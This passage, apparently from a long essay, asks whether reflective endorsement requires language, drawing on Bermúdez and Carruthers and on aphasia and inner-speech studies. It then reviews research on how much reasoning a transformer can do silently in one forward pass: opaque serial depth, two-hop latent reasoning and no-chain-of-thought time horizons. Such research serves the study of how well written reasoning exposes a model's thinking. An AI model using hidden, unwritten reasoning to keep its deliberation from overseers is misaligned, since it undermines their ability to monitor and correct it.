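To see the appeal of the second premise, suppose Ines is about to write a warm reference for a colleague and half suspects that she is doing it to be liked. To ask whether that is a good reason, she has to keep her wish to be liked in mind long enough to compare it with what she believes, such as that the colleague is careless. If she loses track of the wish whenever she tries to think about it, she has nothing to assess.

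Andy Clark's 1998 essay *Magic Words* explains that language helps us reflect because a sentence is compact and stays the same while moods and circumstances change. Once Ines has told herself "I'm writing this so that he'll like me", she can come back to the sentence later, doubt it, or look for evidence against it, much as she would with somebody else's remark. Clark uses the term "second-order cognitive dynamics" for the resulting ability to think about one's own thinking and so improve it.

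Clark shows that language is useful for reflection, but not that it is necessary. Bernués and Jorba report in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* that Bermúdez considers Clark's account correct but incomplete for this reason, and that he tries to complete it by ruling out the alternatives to language.

He starts from the requirement that the thinker be conscious of whatever represents the thought, which he says must be like either an image or a sentence. People need to see how a thought is put together to tell whether it supports another, and images and maps don't show this. For example, "He cut corners" and "If he cut corners, he'll do it again" share a part, and the inference to "He'll do it again" depends on that part. A mental picture of a man removing a safety guard doesn't mark off that part, and no picture has an obvious way to show "if". That leaves sentences, and since nobody is conscious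 of sentences in Fodor's language of thought, they must be sentences of a public language.

Bermúdez extends the argument even to negation. He holds that a creature can't think that the cat is *not* here unless it can think about whether thoughts are true. If he is right, a creature without language couldn't even silently decide not to write a letter. Butterfill, in his *Review of Thinking without Words* (2004), objects that Bermúdez states this requirement without arguing for it, and that it is unclear how a thought about a cat involves thinking about truth.

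In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words* (Bermudez, 2007), an excerpt from the book, Bermudez says that a certain type of higher-order desire also depends on language, and this is the extension of the argument that matters for reflective endorsement. But Bernués and Jorba point out that when he restated the argument in 2018, he gave only two central cases, evaluating one's own thinking and attributing thoughts to others. To use the later version against wordless endorsement, one therefore has to treat rejecting a desire as a kind of evaluation, like checking whether a belief follows from the evidence. That is plausible for Korsgaard's account, on which a person tests whether an impulse is a reason, but less so for Frankfurt's immune response.

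### Conscious and unconscious appraisal

The premise that reflection takes one's own attitude as its object is close to a definition, and it doesn't apply to silent reasoning about the world, such as Pete's about the clouds. The trouble starts when Bermúdez adds the word "conscious" to the premise. He explicitly aims to explain conscious thinking about thinking. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente report in *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought* (2010) that he concedes there may be unconscious second-order thoughts without natural language. His only reason for ruling out the language of thought is that people aren't conscious of it, so his argument by elimination depends on the restriction to conscious thought. Without that restriction, an inner code with the right structure could do everything he needs a sentence to do.

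The definition of reflective endorsement used here doesn't require consciousness, so Bermúdez's argument supports at most the claim that if a network reflects consciously, it does so in words. Carruthers raises a similar objection about humans in a review of Bermúdez's book. He writes that many people would grant that a certain kind of conscious reflection involves language, but it doesn't follow that all higher-order thought does.

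Bermúdez might answer that an unconscious appraisal isn't the thinker's own. If some process in Ines's brain dampens her wish to be liked without her noticing, perhaps she has no more part in it than in her digestion. Frankfurt invites this reasonable worry by talking of an immune response. But an unconscious appraisal could still be the thinker's own if it is available to the processes by which she settles what to do and say, and so affects more than the one impulse it dampens. Hidden states could meet that condition, and researchers could test for it by changing the states and seeing what else changes.

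### What holds a thought in mind

In the best-known objection to Bermúdez, *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* (Lurz, 2007) argues that the case for language appears to confuse thoughts with their vehicles, or else those vehicles with the representations that people use to hold thoughts in mind.

Suppose that Ines keeps picturing her colleague's grateful face while she considers whether her wish is a good reason to write the letter. The picture keeps her attention on the wish, but it doesn't have to encode the wish or her belief that it is a poor reason. Brain states that she knows nothing about could encode both. Bermúdez's argument works only if the thing she attends to is also the thing that carries the thought, with its whole structure in view. Lurz sees nothing incoherent in the two being different. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente give an example of how little the attended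 item may need to contain. A chairperson can make a speaker aware that she has run out of time by saying "no time", or just as well by pointing at a watch.

Lurz also argues that a parallel argument would undermine Bermúdez's own view that animals without language can do some simple reasoning about their surroundings. If such an animal has to hold the steps of that reasoning consciously in mind, it would seem to need sentences as much as Ines does, and so it couldn't reason at all. If unconscious processes can handle the steps, Bermúdez has to explain why similar processes couldn't handle reasoning about beliefs and desires.

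Bermúdez could reply that a face may keep Ines's mind on her wish but can't show her why the wish is a poor reason, and that reflection includes seeing why it is. But an inner sentence can't show her this unaided either. Ines could recite "wanting to be liked is a poor reason to mislead someone" and still have to see that it is true and that it applies to her. As with the regress of deliberation, that recognition must at some point depend on something other than further sentences.

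### A hidden state as the vehicle

A hidden state would be stable enough to hold a model's inclination in place, and more stable than most human thoughts. Once a transformer has computed the hidden states for a position in the text, they don't change. If a state at the end of the manager's request encodes the model's inclination to agree, that state will be the same 500 tokens later.

A model that answers "No" at once has no later positions to use before it answers, so the thought has to be passed from one layer to another. Most transformers make this easy because each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received instead of replacing it. Something that layer 12 computes can therefore still be available at layer 20. The appraisal would have to take place in a later layer than the thought it appraises.

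Reflection requires more than a stable inclination. A model's inclination to agree, for example, is presumably a pattern in its hidden states, so in a trivial sense something holds every inclination in place. To reflect on the inclination, the model also needs a state that carries the information that it is so inclined, and further computation that uses this information to assess the inclination. A network could have the inclination without such a state, much as a person can be irritable all morning without noticing it.

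Bermúdez would also ask whether a network's thoughts can share parts. To compare the thought that the letter would please the manager with the thought that it would mislead the next employer, a network has to represent the letter as a part of both. A list of several thousand numbers can do this, since one pattern can stand for the letter in both thoughts and combine with different patterns for the rest. Whether trained networks do it well enough to assess their own inclinations is an empirical question. Some of their states may even be verbalizable, although the networks don't output them as words.

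Bermúdez's argument by elimination can't settle in advance whether reflection needs language. Butterfill points out that Bermúdez himself says "we have little idea of what the vehicle of nonlinguistic thought might be". If so, he can't have eliminated this vehicle, or shown that a thought carried by it couldn't be an object of reflection. The point was about apes and infants, but it also applies to networks. A hidden state is neither a picture nor an English sentence, and the argument gives no reason to expect that every vehicle of thought must be one or the other.

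### Why only sentences?

Bermúdez thinks the sentences of inner speech reveal the structure of a thought, but they may not do so even in humans. Much inner speech consists of fragments like "the meeting!" or "not this way". Martínez-Manrique and Vicente argue that such fragments need interpretation before they express a complete thought, and that Bermúdez rejected maps for the same reason.

He replied that unconscious processing determines what a fragment of inner speech means, so the thinker is aware of a definite content. Bernués and Jorba answer with a dilemma. If unconscious processing determines the content, "supermarket!" should work as well as "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes", and it is hard to see why any words are needed. If the longer sentence is better because it lays out the structure, a formula in logical notation would be better still, but hardly anybody reflects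 in formulas.

The second half of this dilemma seems weak to me because it holds sentences to too high a standard. Ordinary English separates the parts of a thought well enough for most purposes.

The first half of the objection is more serious. People seem to understand their fragments of inner speech and act on them sensibly, so something other than full sentences must do some of what Bermúdez thinks sentences do. A defender can still say that full sentences are needed to lay a thought out for inspection, but not to fix its meaning. Simpson and Valente (2026), in *The philosophy of José Luis Bermúdez*, report that he has since answered both halves and revised parts of his earlier view.

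Peter Carruthers once reached a similar conclusion by a different route. His 1990s paper *Conscious thinking* starts from the idea that a thought is conscious only if the thinker knows about it without having to interpret herself. If inner speech merely expresses thoughts that occur elsewhere in the mind, then Ines learns what she thinks by interpreting her inner sentences, much as she interprets other people's remarks, and her thoughts aren't conscious. Carruthers argued that thoughts which never reach inner speech aren't conscious either. So either inner sentences are part of the thinking itself, or nobody has conscious thoughts of the kind that a sentence can state. He preferred the first view, while allowing that people can also think consciously in images, as when they work out how to fit boxes into the trunk of a car.

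Carruthers later took, in effect, the other option. Shepherd explains in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* that Carruthers came to believe people have no direct access to their own judgments and decisions. They infer them from their inner speech, images and feelings, using the same mental system they use to interpret other people. On this theory, "I'm writing this so that he'll like me" is a clue to Ines's wish, and she could misread it.

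Carruthers relies heavily on cases where people give false explanations of what they did, such as the shoppers and their stockings. Shepherd doubts that these cases support as much as Carruthers claims. He imagines a father, Dan, who gives his daughter the last ice cream sandwich because he pictures her delight. Dan doesn't realize that he always favors her, but he may still be aware of deciding to give her the sandwich. Lurz (2009) adds in *Feigning introspective blindness for thought* that Carruthers's reasons for granting people direct access to their perceptions apply equally to their thoughts.

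The role of language in Carruthers's later theory matters more to the premise that only sentences will do than who wins this dispute. In a post on The Brains Blog, he says that conscious reflection has to use a sensory format, such as inner speech or visual imagery. His explanation is evolutionary. Humans think in sensory formats for the same sort of reason that they have four limbs, because the arrangement was in place long before anyone needed to think about abstract things. He adds that designers of artificial intelligence don't use sensory formats for such subjects. If he is right, even people can reflect consciously without inner speech, and the limits on human reflection come partly from an ancestry that transformers don't share.

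### People who reason with few words or none

Jerry Fodor complained in the London Review of Books that Bermúdez's argument is more or less a priori, relying on reasoning instead of observation. Reflection is difficult to observe without language, because the natural way to find out whether someone is reflecting is to ask. Most researchers have studied false beliefs instead. In a typical test, a character hides some carrots and goes away, and another character moves them. To predict where the first character will look, a participant has to represent a belief she knows to be false.

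Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) gave tests of this kind to S.A., a man with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. S.A. could no longer form or understand grammatical sentences, but he passed. He was only one patient, and he still understood single words. Varley, Siegal and Stephen Want reported a similar result in a second patient in 2001. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) review this and related work in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*. They also cite brain imaging in which language areas respond little while healthy people reason about other minds.

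These results make it hard to believe that attributing a belief always takes a silent sentence. They are weaker evidence about reflective endorsement, since S.A. was reasoning about what somebody else believed, and nobody tested whether he could reject one of his own desires. Carruthers's later theory would make the results more relevant to endorsement, because it holds that people use a single system to understand themselves and others, but theories that separate the two abilities would not.

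Another method is to occupy healthy people's inner speech. Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus (2011) showed silent cartoons to adults aged 19 to 31, who had to pick the right ending while repeating words heard through headphones. Bernués and Jorba report that the repetition lowered performance overall but didn't affect belief attribution in particular. In an earlier experiment by Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers (2007), however, adults who repeated speech failed a nonverbal false-belief test, while adults who tapped a rhythm did not. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe (2012) compared speech with rhythm again and found that speech was no more disruptive. Distraction may therefore explain the earlier failures better than a lack of words does.

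Fewer experiments concern people's thoughts about their own thinking. Bernués and Jorba describe one from 2024 in which children aged four to six learned a made-up category, "blickets", pointed out the blickets among some toys and said how sure they were. When an expert disagreed with them, the children became less sure and looked for more information. In another, children aged two and a half to four and a half showed how sure they were of an answer by pointing to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character, and could ask for a clue when they felt they needed one. Inner speech is thought to develop at about six or seven, so Bernués and Jorba conclude that these children were assessing their beliefs without it. But children talk aloud to themselves before they learn to do so silently, and Bernués and Jorba admit that the experiments don't rule out such talk.

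Bernués and Jorba put most weight on a 1981 experiment by Jonathan Evans and P. G. Brooks. Participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises such as "If it is not a triangle, then it is not red", and some had to count aloud repeatedly as they did so. Those who counted were no less accurate, and they answered faster. Bernués and Jorba call the evidence on this kind of thinking conclusive, which is too strong, because the researchers had already supplied the sentences, and Bermúdez accepts that a written or spoken sentence can hold a thought in place as well as a silent one can.

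Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt (2008) gave beepers to 30 students, who noted what was in their minds at random moments and described it later in interviews. On average, 26 percent of the samples included inner speech, and 22 percent included unsymbolized thinking, meaning a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols. Estimates of inner speech vary a lot with the method, however, and Martínez-Manrique and Vicente mention an older study that put it at 75 percent.

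If we take the students' reports at face value, wordless thought is common, though wordless *reflection* may not be. In one of Hurlburt's standard examples, a woman is wondering whether a friend will turn up in his car or his truck, and she isn't thinking about her own attitudes. Bernués and Jorba point out that when she describes this experience to an interviewer, she is thinking about a thought that was never in words. This counts against Bermúdez's claim that the target thought must be in words. But she examines the thought by talking, so it isn't a case of reflecting without language.

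Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little or no inner speech, a condition the researchers call anendophasia, with 47 who reported a great deal of inner speech. The first group was worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed, but it was no worse at switching between tasks. None of the tests involved appraising a motive. Still, if reflection required silent sentences, people with almost no inner speech should have had obvious trouble reflecting, and Bernués and Jorba think it telling that nobody noticed the condition until recently. Some of these people may reflect by talking aloud or writing, but they seem unlikely to do so every time they have second thoughts about a wish.

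### Learning to reflect and reflecting

The best evidence for the importance of language comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a sign language after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested eight adults, aged about 27 on average, who had learned an early form of the language as children, and ten younger signers, aged about 17, who had learned a richer form. The test presented a story in pictures and required very little language. The older signers used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they generally failed to show that they understood false beliefs. The younger signers did much better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs also improved.

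The groups were tiny, and the study can't fully separate the effect of having words for mental states from that of having conversations about them. Like the aphasia tests, it also concerns other people's beliefs. But the older signers had spent more than two decades among other people, so social experience alone apparently hadn't taught them what most hearing children understand by about five.

S.A. could still work out what someone falsely believed after losing most of his language, while the older signers could not, even though they had a language. Both findings make sense if people need language to acquire this ability but not each time they use it. Similarly, many people learn to tie a bowline from a story about a rabbit that comes out of its hole and runs round a tree. They might never have learned the knot without the story, but years later they tie it without thinking of the rabbit.

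Lev Vygotsky's *Thought and Language* (1934) suggests how reflection could begin as conversation and later do without words. In his account, children first use speech with other people, then talk aloud to themselves to guide what they are doing, and finally turn this talk into silent speech, which becomes more and more abbreviated. A father might ask his son, "Do you want the truck only because your sister has it?" Later the boy might ask himself the same question aloud, and later still he may need only the thought "jealous". It would be a short step from there to noticing the motive and letting it go without words, though Vygotsky's account doesn't prove that anyone takes that step.

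Part of Bermúdez's view could still be true given the distinction. He writes that only creatures participating in a public language can think about thoughts, and that might be true because only they can learn to. But his premises are about what has to be in the thinker's mind each time they think about a thought, and the evidence from adults mostly goes against those premises.

A language model trained on human text could meet the condition on acquiring reflection and still reflect silently. During training, the network predicts the next token in that text, which includes passages where people examine their motives. Suppose one of them reads, "I said yes because I couldn't bear to disappoint him, and that was cowardly." The network can predict "cowardly" better if its hidden states represent the writer's motive and how it falls short. Training stores the ability to produce those states in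 the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer computes. The model uses the same weights when it later handles the manager's request for a reference, whether or not it writes about motives. If it uses them to appraise its own pull toward agreeing in a similar way, it can do so before it produces the word "No".

That condition may not hold for language models. Vygotsky's boy learns to question his own wish from someone who has just watched him act on it. A model mostly learns from strangers' descriptions of their own wishes, which might make it an excellent judge of characters in novels without helping it understand its own inclinations. Developers also train models on reasoning that the models write themselves. This is closer to a child talking aloud, because the text is about the task at hand and affects what the model does next. But this training often rewards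 correct answers to mathematics or programming problems, which seldom require a model to notice its own desire to please someone.

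## What a network can infer in a single pass

If a model appraises its wish to please before it writes "No", it has only a single forward pass to do so. Mathematics limits how much inference can fit into a pass, and experiments show how much of that capacity trained networks use. Most of the experiments are about things like state capitals and competition mathematics, and none is about a model's motives, but a silent appraisal would have to use the same mechanisms.

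### Depth between written tokens

Serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computing steps between one written token and the next. In a transformer with L layers it is about L layer-steps, because each layer needs the output of the one below it, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through a token. Writing T tokens before the answer raises the limit for the whole computation to about T × L, although the depth between tokens stays the same. For the 32-layer network, writing 80 tokens of misgivings first raises the limit on the chain leading to "No" from 32 layer-steps to 81 × 32 = 2,592.

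Layers are a crude unit, because each one carries out many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore count smaller steps. They imagine rebuilding the network as a circuit of components that each combine at most two numbers, and they count the components on the longest path from input to output. Such a circuit can add up 4,096 numbers in only 12 steps, by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. For Google's openly available Gemma 3 models, they calculate depths of at most 4,490 for the smallest model they examined and 11,662 for the largest.

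Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a somewhat different set of components and give an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here d is the length of a hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the input, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and the manager's 600-token request, the depth is 32 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 2,400. Doubling the length of the request would add only 32 steps, and doubling the length of the hidden states would add 128, but doubling the number of layers would double the total.

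The absolute figures depend on what counts as a single step, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret architecture's depth as a multiple of a public one's. They find that depth has grown slowly in openly available models. Developers have mostly lengthened computations by having models write more.

### Problems that have to be done in order

Most theorists believe that extra parallel work can't always make up for a limit on depth. For example, suppose you have a list of one-way roads and must say whether any route leads from one town to another. You can read all the roads at once, but which ones matter depends on which towns you can reach, and that depends on other roads.

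In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, along with the earlier result for models that answer without writing any steps.

| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
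|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Also any task of updating a fixed set of states while reading the input once |
| About n² | Also the road problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is some fixed power of n |

TC⁰ is roughly the set of problems that simple units working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds, though the number of units may grow with the input. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is only about ten steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few steps would help solve. Their positive results assume a slightly modified transformer. The claim that a transformer needs written steps for the harder problems rests on unproven conjectures that most theorists accept.

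Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion with more realistic assumptions about rounding. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on four problems. One, adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division, is easy to do in parallel because the order of the additions doesn't matter. The other three, combining shuffles, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a logic circuit, seem to require steps in order. Networks that answered these three at once needed many layers or failed altogether, whereas shallow networks could solve them by writing out steps.

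According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰.

These bounds, like the theorems of He and colleagues, concern inputs that keep growing, so they don't establish whether 32 layers are enough for one 600-token request. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, think it is unclear how much the bounds matter in practice for models with more than a hundred layers. Much of the deliberation can also happen in parallel. A network can identify the safety violations, the manager's tone and the purpose of a reference letter at the same time, and only steps that depend on the results of others have to run in sequence.

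However, the theorems concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. Recalling a single fact also seems to take several layers, so a 32-layer network can probably complete far fewer than 32 hops, or inference steps that each depend on the previous step's result.

### From Dallas to Austin

The simplest test of silent inference is a two-hop question, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To work out the answer, one has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity, because it links the two facts without appearing in the question or the answer.

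A model that answers "Austin" at once may have composed the two facts in this way. But Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so the model may instead have memorized a link between them that doesn't involve Texas.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the bridge inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic.

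1. They trained a second, more legible network to imitate part of the model. It has 30 million features, many of which become active for one recognizable concept, such as Texas.
2. They gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced which features promoted which others. The features for Dallas promoted those for Texas, and these combined with the features for "capital" to promote "Austin".
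3. They returned to the original model and suppressed groups of features one at a time. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" did the reverse, leaving Texas largely unchanged.
4. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, in the original sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

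Substituting another state for Texas inside the network changed the answer to that state's capital, even though the word "Dallas" was still in the prompt. A pure shortcut from Dallas would still have led to "Austin". Suppressing Dallas also weakened Texas. Together, these results are good evidence that the network inferred Texas from Dallas and used it to reach Austin, without writing the word "Texas".

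Lindsey and colleagues also found, however, that the same model used both the two-step route and a memorized shortcut on the same question. They say that their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from the successful cases. The experiment therefore shows that silent composition happens, but not how often.

### Removing the shortcuts

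In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often models answer questions by combining facts internally, without shortcuts. They kept only questions whose starting point and answer did not appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' unpublished training data. They also dropped questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. These precautions matter because 85 percent of the questions in an earlier test were open to such shortcuts.

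They then tested 41 models and calculated what they call latent composability, the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly without writing the bridge entity. They counted only questions for which the model can recall both facts separately, so a model that can't recall someone's birth year isn't penalized for failing to say who won a prize that year.

The best models scored about 80 percent when the bridge between the two facts was a country and about 5 percent when it was a year. So a model might be able to give a person's year of birth, and name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for that year, but almost never name the winner in one pass when given only the person. Scores were much higher with written reasoning and varied much less with the type of bridge. Without written reasoning, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

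The 80 percent figure comes from the 166 questions, out of 7,232 in the set, that go through countries. Of those, 138 ask about the country where a university is located, which is too narrow a sample to conclude that models compose geographical facts well in general. The failure with years is better supported, because 6,975 questions go through years, and Yang and colleagues found a likely reason for part of it. They found the bridge entity in the hidden states more often for the types of question that models answered well, so with years the first hop may often fail to produce a usable result.

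### When two known facts don't combine

To rule out memorization, Balesni and colleagues trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born. All four models had learned the separate facts, and they answered well if they could first write that Russ's wife was Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included hundreds of other two-hop questions with immediate answers.

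The network may recall the first fact in too late a layer to use it, as in the failures Tirosh and colleagues cite, but that should make it fail only about half the questions. When Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into one model's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, the model still failed. Rewarding the network for representing "Hay" partway through didn't help either.

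Models do sometimes succeed, however. In a further experiment, they taught a model which programming languages fictional people liked, then asked it who had created those people's favorite languages. The model had learned about the languages' creators in its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts like these, it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew only about 65 percent of the second facts, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs it could have. Because the people were fictional, the model could not have memorized the answers, which makes this the cleanest demonstration that a network can combine two facts in a single pass.

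Models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The training-document result is weaker evidence of composition, because seeing Russ and Showing together lets a model learn a direct link between them. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can combine them through attention without recalling either from its weights.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because the bridge entity has two roles. In learning that Russ is married to Hay, the network learns to produce a state that makes it *write* "Hay". Finding Hay's birthplace requires the kind of state the network has after *reading* "Hay", which may be quite different. Writing the name solves the problem because the network then reads it as input. If they are right, words sometimes help a network by converting one of its own results into a form it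 can use, a more modest role than Bermúdez gives them.

The request for a reference is in some respects an easy case, because the violations and the manager's hopes are all in the prompt, where the network can attend to them. But the model's own inclination to agree isn't written there, so the results for facts in the prompt don't show whether a network can use information about that inclination in the same way.

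Newer models can chain more facts together. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of his two-hop questions and 34 percent of his three-hop questions without written reasoning. The questions used real facts that models could be expected to know. With four hops, every model he tested was at or near chance.

### From hops to minutes

Counting hops works for trivia but not for a chess puzzle or a piece of code. A no-chain-of-thought time horizon puts different tasks on one scale by measuring how long a human needs for each. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarize *Think Fast*, a 2026 study they carried out with colleagues on 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The researchers assembled 43 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, covering mathematics,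 coding, general knowledge and other subjects, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

For each model, they fitted a curve to its successes and failures, of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a log t + b))

where p(t) is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a human time t. The slope a is negative, because models do worse on longer tasks. The horizon is the time at which p(t) is one half, so log t = −b/a.

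GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, with a very wide 95 percent interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. Earlier researchers had found a doubling time about half as long for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning.

A task that takes a person three minutes may involve less than three minutes of dependent steps, because the person may spend most of that time reading or doing sums that a network can do in parallel. The human times are also partly guesswork, since the team measured some, took others from existing data and had a language model estimate the rest. Some benchmarks test recall more than reasoning, so memorization accounts for part of the result.

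Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound, because models trained to write out their reasoning may do worse than they could when they have to answer at once. They suggest that three minutes might be enough for some single decisions, including whether to comply with an instruction. The model in the reference-letter example faces that decision, but a model can decide to refuse without appraising its wish to comply.

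### GPT-6 Astra and the ten imaginary benchmarks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *Think Fast* team tested it within days. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concludes that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The team had expected about 7 minutes by 2028, based on the earlier trend.

This estimate depends heavily on unobserved results, because Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and the set contained few long tasks on which it would fail. The curve therefore slopes down only gently. When the slope a is close to zero, a small change in the data greatly changes −b/a. The fitted horizon came out in hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

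To steepen the curve, the team added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks that would take a human 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every question. They chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks on which Astra had scored nearly perfectly. The table shows how much the median estimate changes with other choices. The calculations use only the 31 benchmarks with short answers.

| Hypothetical benchmarks scored at zero | Median horizon | 95 percent interval |
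|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no meaningful limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail four-day tasks if it couldn't write anything down. It already does badly on some short tasks, and solved only 31 percent of the sudoku puzzles. But the number of assumed failures to add is subjective. Dropping the benchmarks that Astra had saturated gives an estimate of about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. The team also mentions a 30-minute estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, but it covers only mathematics.

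The evidence for a large improvement is better than the evidence for any particular number of minutes. When answering immediately, GPT-5.5 got 39 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems right, and Astra got 77 percent of the same problems right. Scores rose from 44 to 100 percent on a benchmark of causal reasoning, and from 28 to 92 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles presented as text. The team gave Astra a different instruction to answer immediately and sampled one answer per question instead of eight. Those differences seem too small to explain gains of this size, and OpenAI's system recorded no hidden reasoning tokens.

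Greater depth doesn't obviously explain the gains either. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. They note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Even so, its advantage probably comes partly from using its depth better, perhaps because it runs layers in a loop, as some reports suggest.

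### Questions inside questions

An informal test suggests that six-hop questions are not easy for Astra, even though its time horizon is half an hour and someone who knew the relevant facts could answer one in a minute or two. The test's author wrote 24 questions, most of them nested so that each answer supplied the starting point for the next. He put them to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at least 20 times each, and told the models to answer with their first token. He kept the answers out of the published text so that future models wouldn't learn them in training.

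The questions in one family share their last three steps. The model has to find the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The shortest version names the city. The next names a river, and the model has to find the capital city farthest downstream on it. A longer version gives a town, from which the model has to work out the river, and the longest gives a famous person born in that town.

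| What the question names | Hops to the answer | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The river | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| A town on the river | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| A person born in the town | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70 and 62 percent could easily be chance, since each figure comes from only 50 attempts. The last drop is more informative because the added hop asks only for the birthplace of one of the most famous people in history, which Astra surely knows. Adding it still cut accuracy by about two-thirds, so the difficulty seems to come more from the length of the chain than from gaps in Astra's knowledge. This evidence is limited, though, because it covers one family of questions and each figure comes from repeating a single question.

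Chains of recalled facts may be especially hard for a network. Astra correctly answered every question in n-hop lookup, a task in the *Think Fast* benchmarks with chains of up to ten links. If all the links are in the prompt, a network needn't follow them one by one. It can connect each item to the next in one round, then combine those connections in later rounds to reach two places along, then four, then eight, so ten links take about four rounds. A network can't do this with facts in its weights, because each recalled fact determines which one it must recall next.

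An appraisal might take about four dependent steps. The model would have to register that it is inclined to agree, trace this to the manager's evident wish for a yes, judge that this is a poor reason to mislead the next employer, and give the inclination less weight. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never managed four steps of recalling facts about rivers and airports, whereas Astra usually did. But registering an inclination may take fewer layers than recalling an airport's name, or more, or the network may be unable to do it. The count therefore gives no reason to think that such an appraisal is too long for a single pass, at least in the newest models, but it is not evidence that one takes place.

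### Filler tokens

The simplest explanation of why written reasoning helps, that the model uses what it has written, can't be the whole explanation. The evidence comes from experiments with filler tokens, which have no content relevant to the question. *Think Fast* added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of a question, told Astra they were filler, and again required an immediate answer.

Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics was 77.1 percent without filler tokens. Ten filler tokens raised it by about 2 percentage points, 100 raised it by 9.5, and 500 raised it by 12.4 (interval 10.0 to 14.6). Using 1,000 brought no further gain. On a benchmark that involves computing hashes, 500 filler tokens added about 4 points. But on a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

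The numbers contain no information about the problem, so any help must come from the network's computation at their positions. Each extra token gives the network another set of hidden states. Its layers can attend to the question at the positions of "1" to "500", and the final position can then attend to the results. The network might use the extra states to try several approaches at once or to store partial results, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

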